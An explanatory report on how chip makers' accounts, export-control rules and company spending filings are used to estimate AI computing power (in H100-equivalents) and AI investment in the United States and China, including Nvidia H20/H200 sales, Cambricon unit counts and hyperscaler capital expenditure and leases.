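# What public records reveal about AI computing power and investment in the United States and China

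## What is being counted, and who wants to know

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model consists of such calculations, and so does inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The American company Nvidia sells the most AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own, and the Chinese company Huawei has a series called Ascend. Thousands of these chips work together in a data center, and each one at full load draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven.

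The number of AI chips in a country has become a common measure of its capacity for AI. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), calls them the most important physical input to building and running AI systems. It puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Talent and good algorithms also matter, but chips are easier to count, since one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by the end of 2025. To estimate how many are in the United States or China, outsiders rely mostly on records made for other purposes: company accounts, customs declarations, building permits, satellite images, court papers and leaks to the press.

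### The H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips is not very informative, because the fastest models on the market calculate more than ten times as fast as the slowest. Analysts therefore convert each model into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, defines the conversion as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

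"8-bit" refers to the number format. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise and arithmetic faster. On most chips, halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so the ratios between chips are nearly the same at 16-bit peak speeds. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 16-bit peaks, in trillions of operations per second, as 989 for the H100, 752 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 2,250 for Nvidia's newer B200.

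For the Ascend 910C, 752 ÷ 989 gives 0.76, usually rounded to 0.8. For the B200, 2,250 ÷ 989 gives 2.3, but most B200s sit in larger systems that Nvidia rates 10% higher per chip, which brings the figure to the 2.5 that analysts commonly use. Nvidia slowed down a third chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. A million H20s therefore equal 150,000 H100e, and a million B200s equal 2.5 million.

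These are specifications on paper, and Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy. A chip also has to fetch data from its memory and exchange data with its neighbours, and a fast processor that waits for data is idle. The figures that Blablová and Rahman collected show how the ranking shifts with the measure (ratios to the H100 in brackets):

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) |
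|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 (0.76) | 3,200 (0.97) | 540 (0.60) |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 (2.28) | 8,000 (2.42) | 1,800 (2.00) |

The unit is most misleading for the H20. Nvidia reduced the number of computing cores but kept the fast memory, and inference depends heavily on memory because the chip rereads the model repeatedly as it generates an answer. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. It also estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which it counts as only 224,000 H100e. If each H20 serves users at least as well as an H100, the conversion understates their value for inference more than sixfold. The unit is a better guide to their value for training.

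Epoch AI has since built an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and for communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power alone. The older unit is still the usual one, partly because peak speeds are available for almost every chip.

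The formula also leaves out software. Developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and badly documented, and Blablová and Rahman report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek got about 60% of an H100's performance from the Ascend 910C in its own tests. At 0.6 H100e per chip instead of 0.77, the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in ChinaTalk's estimate would count as 390,000 H100e instead of about 500,000. Reliability is harder to quantify. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts chips that have burnt out or gone out of use.

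### Owned, located, usable, running

A count of China's AI chips can mean the chips that Chinese companies own, the chips on Chinese soil, the chips that Chinese companies can use, or the chips that are running. These counts can differ widely. In November 2026, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to the mainland. That is more computing power than the 460,000 H100e of foreign chips that, by ChinaTalk's estimate, China had lawfully bought in all the years before. The stored H200s do not count as running, but they do count as owned by Chinese companies if Chinese buyers have paid for them. Whether they are in China depends on whose rules apply, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing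 regards the chips as still awaiting import.

Chinese companies can also own and use chips that never enter the mainland. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved Chinese buyer could have up to about 100,000 H200s under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Other Chinese companies rent foreign-owned chips. Computing power accessed from abroad makes up over a third of ChinaTalk's total for China.

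Ownership is an equally poor guide to who uses the chips in America. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Yet most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), and the owners' customers may be in any country. Sales figures can also include chips that are not yet in use, because Epoch AI counts a chip once its maker has delivered it, and installation can take months more.

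A country's compute stock is all the computing power it has accumulated, but it can be confused with sales, which show only what was added in a quarter or a year. The computing power that chip makers ship each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest twelve months account for 60% of all the computing power ever shipped, and the latest two years for 84%. A country that loses access to new chips for a year therefore falls behind quickly, even though it keeps the chips it had.

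The amount of computing power a dollar buys depends heavily on the chip. At Epoch AI's estimated average prices, a billion dollars in 2024 bought about 82,000 H20s (12,000 H100e), 35,000 H100s, or B200 systems totaling 67,000 H100e. A Chinese company restricted to H20s thus paid more than five times as much per unit of arithmetic as an American company with the newest chips, though the gap in inference was much smaller. Capital expenditure, the figure that companies publish, is an even less direct measure of computing power because it also covers buildings, servers and much else besides chips.

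### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

American export controls determine which chips China can lawfully buy, and therefore which records include them. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought the same Nvidia chips as everyone else, chiefly the A100. ChinaTalk considers its estimate of those purchases the least certain part of its count of lawful imports. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls within the US Commerce Department, began requiring licenses for the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Their arithmetic speed and value in H100e stayed about the same. Because Nvidia made these models only for China, outsiders could attribute their sales to China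 with some confidence.

BIS tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that, by BIS's own account, the first version had let China buy chips that trained models almost as well as the best ones. The new limits on processing performance ruled out the A800 and H800, and from February 2024 Nvidia sold the H20 instead. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. These controls affect how many chips Huawei can make.

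The US government placed export controls on the H20 on 9 April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The company's regulatory filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, defines the controlled chips by memory bandwidth and the speed of their links. By using these measures, the government in effect conceded that arithmetic speed was the wrong test for this chip. The ban also removed the main lawful flow of American AI chips to China from Nvidia's accounts, while chips that reached Chinese users through smuggling or rental were recorded elsewhere, if at all. In August 2025 the US government allowed H20 sales again in return for 15% of the proceeds, but by then Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the chip.

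BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* loosened the rules further in January 2026 by opening case-by-case review to the much faster H200 and similar chips. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, lists the two thresholds in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and "total processing performance", which is speed multiplied by the number of bits, must be below 21,000. The H200 qualifies, with a processing performance of about 989 × 16 = 15,800, but the B200, at 36,000, does not. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, so an H200 made in Taiwan passes through the United States on its way to China. American import statistics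 therefore overstate the number of chips that stay in the country unless these shipments are subtracted.

H200 deliveries to China lagged behind the licenses. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described shipments as negligible, and the first H200s arrived in August. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped. At $22,000 to $30,000 a chip, Epoch AI's price range for 2025, that revenue corresponds to between 80,000 and 110,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reported in the Hong Kong warehouses. Nvidia may have booked the others in a different quarter or sold them through intermediaries elsewhere, or the press figure may be too high.

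The latest change concerns rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. License applications may in time document the use of rented chips, which has so far left few records.

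### Who needs the number

Officials need the count to judge whether the controls work. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If that is right, the controls had serious gaps; at the low end of the same estimate, less than half that amount got through. Analysts of the competition between the two countries want to know how large the American lead is and whether it is growing. Anyone asking whether the two governments could agree to limit AI development also needs the count, because a cap on computing power is worth little if neither side can check the other's stock with considerable precision. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. With that much uncertainty, an inspector could not tell a country that kept to its limit from one that had doubled it.

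Public records on AI computing power have gaps in both the United States and China, so the common view that America is transparent and China opaque needs testing, and the result may differ from one kind of record to the next. That view rests on the audited accounts that large American technology companies publish and on the country's open press and courts, and some of the evidence supports it. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its figures for Nvidia, which are based on reported revenue, whereas for Huawei it has to combine the estimates of outside analysts. But its least certain figures are for an American company, Amazon, and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon states in its annual report how many units it made and sold, which Nvidia does not do consistently. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, none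 would say. BIS used to publish a yearly report on trade with China but, as of September 2025, had issued none since 2022.

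## From chip makers' accounts to numbers of chips

Chip makers publish what they earn more readily than what they ship, so most estimates of chip numbers start from revenue. The estimator finds a company's revenue from AI chips in a given period, splits it among the models then on sale, divides each model's part by its average selling price to get a number of chips, and converts the chips to H100-equivalents:

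H100e = AI chip revenue × the model's share ÷ average selling price × H100e per chip

An error at any step carries through to the result. If customers paid 10% more per chip than the estimator assumed, the estimated count will be 10% too high.

Nvidia's accounts supply the first figure almost directly. The company reports revenue for a data center division, which includes its mainstream AI chips but not its gaming or car chips, and divides it into "compute" and "networking". In fiscal 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025), the division took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute. Estimators leave out networking, the cables and switches between chips. Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of the compute total. Server parts are a bigger problem, because Nvidia sells some chips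 on their own and some in complete servers, and a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone. Most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, so Epoch AI widens its price ranges instead of making a separate deduction for server parts.

Epoch AI splits the revenue by chip model, relying mostly on remarks Nvidia's executives made when presenting quarterly results. The executives said Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI rounds minor products down to zero, so it counts their revenue as extra H100s.

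Chip prices are the least reliable input. Published figures for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some sources give the price of the bare chip and others a share of the price of a server. The best evidence is a statement in late 2025 by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean roughly $30,000 per chip. It settled on ranges of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

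### The H20s that China bought

The H20 suits this method well, because Nvidia made it for China alone and sold it there throughout fiscal 2025 and for part of the following quarter. For fiscal 2025 the calculation is short:

- $102.3 billion of compute revenue × 13% = $13.3 billion from H20s
- $13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 per chip = 1.09 million H20s
- 1.09 million × 0.15 = about 164,000 H100e

Two figures support the 13%. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although that includes products other than the H20. H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 were also about 13% of compute revenue, although the US government stopped exports before the quarter ended. The price comes from press reports of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, and Epoch AI uses a wider range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024. That wider range gives 890,000 to 1.33 million chips, or 133,000 to 200,000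 H100e.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated 2024 shipments of the H20 at about 1 million chips, for more than $12 billion. That chip count is within 10% of the calculated figure, but the two numbers are not independent. Dividing $12 billion by 1 million chips gives $12,000 each, the price that the same few press reports had quoted. If large Chinese buyers negotiated a price of $10,000, both estimates of the number of chips are too low.

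For the quarter to April 2025, sales of $4.6 billion at an average price of $11,400 add another 400,000 chips. That brings the total to 1.49 million, which matches the count of about 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk made using Epoch AI's data.

### Other lawful sales, and the H200

ChinaTalk lists the following purchases of American AI chips up to the H20 ban in April 2025:

| Model | Maker | Chips | H100e |
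|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 600 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power. The H800, on sale for about a year, makes up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the computing power. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the table's total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and most of that width comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. The AMD figure is also uncertain. AMD designed the MI308X for China, but Epoch AI considers it unclear whether the company shipped it there in volume before the April 2025 controls, which led AMD to take an $800 million charge.

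Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations*, reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the first full quarter after the ban. Washington then granted licenses, but the H20 brought in only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. That is enough to buy about 4,400 chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that large orders had never materialized, and cited geopolitical tension and competition.

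In August 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to 25 October, assuming no data center compute revenue from China. It reported $115.8 billion, and $2.4 billion of licensed H200 sales to China accounts for nearly a third of the difference. That money would buy 80,000 to 110,000 H200s. Each counts as one H100e, so they add between 17% and 24% to the total in the table above. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the forecast for the following quarter, $130 billion, again assumes no such revenue from China. Since Nvidia had sales to China in the October quarter despite the same assumption, this one is better read as caution than as a forecast of zero shipments, though this time Kress has also said that shipments have stopped.

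China's share of Nvidia's business has become small enough to be lost in rounding. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of data center revenue, which reached $107.6 billion. An error of one percentage point in China's share would change the estimate by more than $1 billion a quarter, or 36,000 to 49,000 H200s.

### Billed in one country, installed in another

Nvidia's accounts break down revenue by country according to the customer's billing address, but the chips may go elsewhere. This makes the breakdown an unreliable way to estimate China's share of a chip that Nvidia sells worldwide. If a Taiwanese server maker buys chips for a data center in Texas, the revenue counts as Taiwanese and the figure for the United States is too low. If a Chinese company orders through a subsidiary in Singapore for a site in Malaysia, the sale counts as Singaporean. Revenue from China can also overstate the number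 of chips in China, because a buyer in Beijing can pay for H200s that stay outside the mainland.

This problem largely doesn't affect sales of the China-only models, but it does affect sales of the H200, which Nvidia also sells in other countries. Estimates of lawful H200 sales to China therefore depend on Nvidia choosing to state a separate figure, as it did for the quarter to October 2026. The company's other breakdown splits data center revenue by type of customer rather than location, and secwatch.observer gives $60.1 billion for hyperscalers and $47.5 billion for smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises.

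### American chips without a sales figure

Until recently, Google kept all its AI chips, called TPUs, to use itself or rent out, so its accounts show no chip sales from which to estimate how many it made. Epoch AI instead uses the accounts of Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for fiscal 2024. Its executives have said that roughly 65% to 70% of such revenue comes from custom chips and the rest from networking, which puts custom chip revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer that year, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

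For 2025, the starting figure is $20 billion. Custom chips account for about $13 billion of that, and Google's share of the custom chips is around $12 billion, this time based on analysts' estimates that its share is 90%. As a check, Epoch AI scaled up Google's 2024 spending with Broadcom by about 75%, the growth in Google's capital expenditure, and got $12 billion to $13 billion.

TPUs also have no public price. Epoch AI adds up the estimated cost of the processor, the memory, the packaging and the remaining parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

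price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. At a gross margin of 60%, Google pays $12,500. But Broadcom's executives have only hinted at the margin, and Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible. Over that range, the price rises from $10,000 to $14,300, and the number of chips that $12 billion would buy falls from 1.2 million to 840,000. The mix of models affects the count even more. At Epoch AI's median prices, the same money buys 1 million v7s or 2.9 million of the smaller v6e. The estimated split between models is based largely on conversations with industry experts, and Google publishes no volumes that could be used to check the result.

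AMD sells its AI chips, the Instinct series, to outside customers, but it reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. It has disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Revenue for most other quarters can only be roughly estimated. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up 25% to 40% of its division's $3.24 billion in revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Uncertainty about prices makes the number of chips sold even less certain.

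Some American chips are even harder to count. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own AI chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Epoch AI leaves both companies out and believes that all the makers it omits, including those outside the United States, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It counts about 20 million H100e from the makers it covers, and even a few percent of that would be as much as China has lawfully bought from American companies.

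### Estimates against disclosures

A chip maker occasionally gives a shipment figure after outsiders have estimated it, or while they are still refining their model. Three comparisons are possible:

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Estimate ÷ figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
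| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 |

Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately. Epoch AI's errors for Nvidia partly cancel out, so its total of 6.84 million chips is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, the estimate in H100e is about 7% too low. The top of Epoch AI's 90% intervals is typically twice the bottom, so the model was more accurate here than its stated uncertainty would suggest.

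The result for Hopper is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's disclosure. At the $25,000 per chip that Huang's numbers imply, the model would have estimated 5 million Hopper chips from the same revenue, a quarter too many. Huang's totals also exclude China, so they can't be used to check the H20 estimate.

The Trainium2 is a chip that Amazon designs and mostly rents to the AI company Anthropic. Amazon does not sell it, so Epoch AI could not base an estimate on chip revenue. It started instead from two large data centers in Indiana and Mississippi, which it believed held about a million of the chips by the end of 2025, and scaled that number up using the share of all Trainium2s it expected to be there. In early January 2026 it published an estimate of 2.5 million. A month later Amazon announced that over 1.4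 million had "landed". If the count at the two sites was right, they held nearly three quarters of the total, at the upper end of what Epoch AI's published assumptions allow. The error probably came from extrapolating to the rest of Amazon's fleet.

At about 1.5 Trainium2s to one H100e, the error was about 730,000 H100e, more than all the American chips China had legally bought up to April 2025. Amazon's announcement also left some uncertainty, because "landed" can mean delivered or already running. Estimates for its older chips vary more. Analysts' figures for the number deployed in 2024 imply from 200,000 to a million, but these chips are slow enough to make little difference to Amazon's total.

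### Cambricon's unit counts

Cambricon is based in Beijing, and its shares have traded in Shanghai since 2020. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, includes a table of units: 127,673 made, 117,436 sold and 857,057 in stock at the end of the year. The table has a single line for all "chips and boards", however. It lumps the Siyuan 590, the company's main data center chip, together with small "edge" chips, which go into equipment outside data centers. Epoch AI separates them as follows:

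1. The annual report also gives growth rates. Working backward from these, Cambricon made 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943.
2. Independent estimates put Siyuan 590 shipments in 2024 at 25,000 to 26,000, so Epoch AI treats the 25,042 units as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 units sold as edge chips.
3. Edge chips earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 470 yuan each.
4. They earned 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
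5. Subtracting these from the 117,436 units sold leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The result depends little on the third and fourth steps, which look fragile. Doubling the assumed cost of the edge chips in 2025 raises the number of Siyuan 590s to 114,000, and halving it lowers the number to 103,000. The implied price is also plausible. Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from its cloud products in 2025, or about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per Siyuan 590, just below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan that the press reported that September. The 2024 estimate is consistent with what is known about Cambricon's largest customer, which many observers take to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That customer provided 79% of revenue, and press estimates of ByteDance's purchases, about 20,000 chips, equal 80% of the estimated number of Siyuan 590s.

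The bigger uncertainty is how many H100e a Siyuan 590 equals. Nvidia publishes detailed specifications, so outsiders mainly have to estimate how many chips it sold. For Cambricon's chip, Epoch AI had to rely on press articles and a photographed slide for the speed itself. An 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second gives 0.26 H100e per chip and a total of 29,000 for 2025. The slide's 16-bit speed of 345 trillion gives 0.35 and a total of 38,000.

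Cambricon's stock figure of 857,057 units is a poor guide to how many AI chips it holds. In 2025 the company's cloud products cost it about 26,000 yuan per Siyuan 590 sold. At that cost, that many Siyuan 590s would have been worth over 22 billion yuan, yet Cambricon valued its entire inventory, raw materials included, at 4.9 billion. Most of the units must be cheap chips, or old ones that the company has written down. The inventory's value is more informative than the unit count. At the 2025 cost per chip, it would cover perhaps 190,000 more Siyuan 590s. It nearly tripled during the year, which the company attributed to raw materials.

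Cambricon also gives more detail about its buyers, though it doesn't name them. Its largest customer in 2025 spent 1.7 billion yuan, enough for about 29,000 Siyuan 590s at the average price, and its five largest accounted for 89% of sales. Sales outside mainland China were 67,082 yuan, roughly the price of one chip. An estimator can therefore assign nearly all of Cambricon's output to Chinese customers, which is impossible for Nvidia's sales in either country.

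Cambricon is growing so fast that its annual figures date quickly. Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026) reports revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, up 160% on a year earlier. At the 2025 average price, that would be about 49,000 Siyuan 590s in three months, nearly half of the 2025 total. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, which would require an average of 125,000 a quarter. TrendForce cites Chinese press reports of supply disruptions in late 2025 and of a delay to the next model, the Siyuan 690, until the second half of 2026. The new model will make it harder to estimate chip numbers from quarterly revenue, because that revenue will come from two models with different prices.

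### Other Chinese chip makers

Several smaller Chinese designers have gone public or prepared to, and a company that wants to list its shares has to open its books in a prospectus. ChinaTalk considers its figures for Chinese-made chips likelier to be accurate than those for smuggled or rented ones, because company reports contain much of the necessary data, and it expects further prospectuses to give a clearer view of revenue and shipments. Its counts of chips shipped are as follows:

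| Company | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

The figures in the table end at different dates. Iluvatar's stops at 30 June 2025, and those for Moore Threads and Enflame stop at about the same time. Cambricon's appears to include some chips from early 2026, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to only 135,000. A count that is a year old can miss most of a fast-growing company's chips. TrendForce reports that Moore Threads had revenue of 1.5 billion yuan in 2025, up 243%. If its customers paid as much per unit of computing power as Cambricon's did, about 226,000 yuan per H100e, they bought about 6,600 H100e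 that year, well above the 3,750 in the table for all years up to the middle of 2025.

The seven companies together account for about 107,000 H100e, or 12% of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the estimated total, and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu together for about 11%. Cambricon's unusually full accounts cover only about a twentieth of the computing power Chinese chip designers have supplied.

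## What spending reports reveal about investment

Companies that buy AI chips also publish accounts, and the largest American buyers do so every quarter. US law requires a listed company to file a Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, after each of the first three quarters of its financial year, and a longer, audited Form 10-K after the fourth. The cash flow statement in these filings shows how much the company paid for property and equipment. The notes to the accounts cover its leases, including those that have not started, and its purchase commitments, the sums it has promised to suppliers by contract.

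No rule requires a company to state how much of this spending is for AI, how many chips it bought or where it put them. The annual report splits long-lived assets between the United States and other countries, but those totals combine chips with warehouses and offices. The filings still contain more than the press releases that accompany them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, published both on 28 October 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 10-Q's figures for Alphabet's future spending: $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases yet to begin, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

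### Capital expenditure in America

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The lease figures in the table date from around mid-2026 and come from Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Leases signed but not started |
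|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | $137 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $85 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $329 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | $279 billion |

Amazon's figure is the hardest to read as AI spending. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. The cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's total, or 65%. The quarterly total itself depends on what is counted. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are rentals that accountants treat almost as purchases, whereas the Chinese journalist 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for the same three months.

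The growth in Amazon's capital spending is a better guide to its AI investment than the total. Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, and attributed the increase primarily to AI. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion over that period, and the purchases exceeded that by $42.4 billion, for a total of about $211 billion. The increase was 45% of that total. AI's share is probably higher, since Amazon was already buying AI chips the year before.

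Microsoft and Alphabet divide their spending by how long the assets last, which helps separate chips from buildings. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and the rest on data centers that last up to 40. At Microsoft, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), about 75% of capital expenditure was for short-lived assets such as processors; a year earlier, the share was half. Microsoft's total grew by 30%, while the short-lived part nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of that increase was inflation, as 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that its finance chief, Amy Hood, included higher memory and storage costs in the short-lived spending.

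Capital expenditure also excludes chips that a company makes for sale. Google has begun selling complete systems built around its TPUs, and unsold systems count as inventory. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. Alphabet's managers linked the cost of this inventory to TPU sales, but Alphabet does not disclose in its accounts how much of it consists of TPUs. Once sold, the systems may appear in the customer's capital expenditure.

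### Leases, joint ventures and rented chips

When a company rents a data center instead of building one, the effect on its capital expenditure depends on the type of lease. An ordinary rental, called an operating lease, counts as a running cost, not capital expenditure. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital expenditure at their full value when they begin. Meta's figure includes only the principal it repaid on such leases during the quarter (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). A $10 billion finance lease would therefore add $10 billion to Microsoft's figure at once, but add to Meta's over many years.

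Capital expenditure and balance sheets exclude leases that have not begun, because a company generally records a lease as a liability only when it can use the building. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together had $1.09 trillion in commitments for such leases, nearly four times the lease liabilities they had already recorded. Reuters cautions against adding this sum to their debts, since it covers payments over many years without the usual discounting to present value. Amazon's share also includes warehouses and aircraft.

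Oracle relies on such leases most heavily. It had $260 billion of them, mostly for data centers due to open between its 2027 and 2029 financial years, compared with $38 billion of recorded lease liabilities. The leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, which works out at $14 billion to $17 billion a year. Anyone looking only at Oracle's property purchases would miss this expansion until the chips arrived.

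Meta's financing of Hyperion, its giant data center in Louisiana, takes the project out of the headline spending figure altogether. Meta put the project into a joint venture, kept 20% and left the other 80% to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. It also has a 20% stake in a project in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to pay a fifth, or $8.2 billion. Outside investors therefore supply $32.8 billion, nearly as much as Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Meta starts paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and on the Louisiana site in 2029.

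During construction, at least four fifths of the cost is therefore missing from Meta's capital expenditure. Fitzgerald does not know whether the remaining fifth is in that figure or appears on the balance sheet as an investment. Overcounting is just as easy, because the rent repays the investors for what they spent on construction. Adding the $41 billion to Meta's future lease payments counts much of the building's cost twice.

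Spending reports can count rented chips three times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) names Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power. If CoreWeave buys chips and rents them to Microsoft, which rents them on to OpenAI, then CoreWeave's capital expenditure, Microsoft's lease and OpenAI's computing bill all cover the same chips. A national total should include only the first. Renting also makes the timing of spending harder to predict. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries of what it calls third-party capacity.

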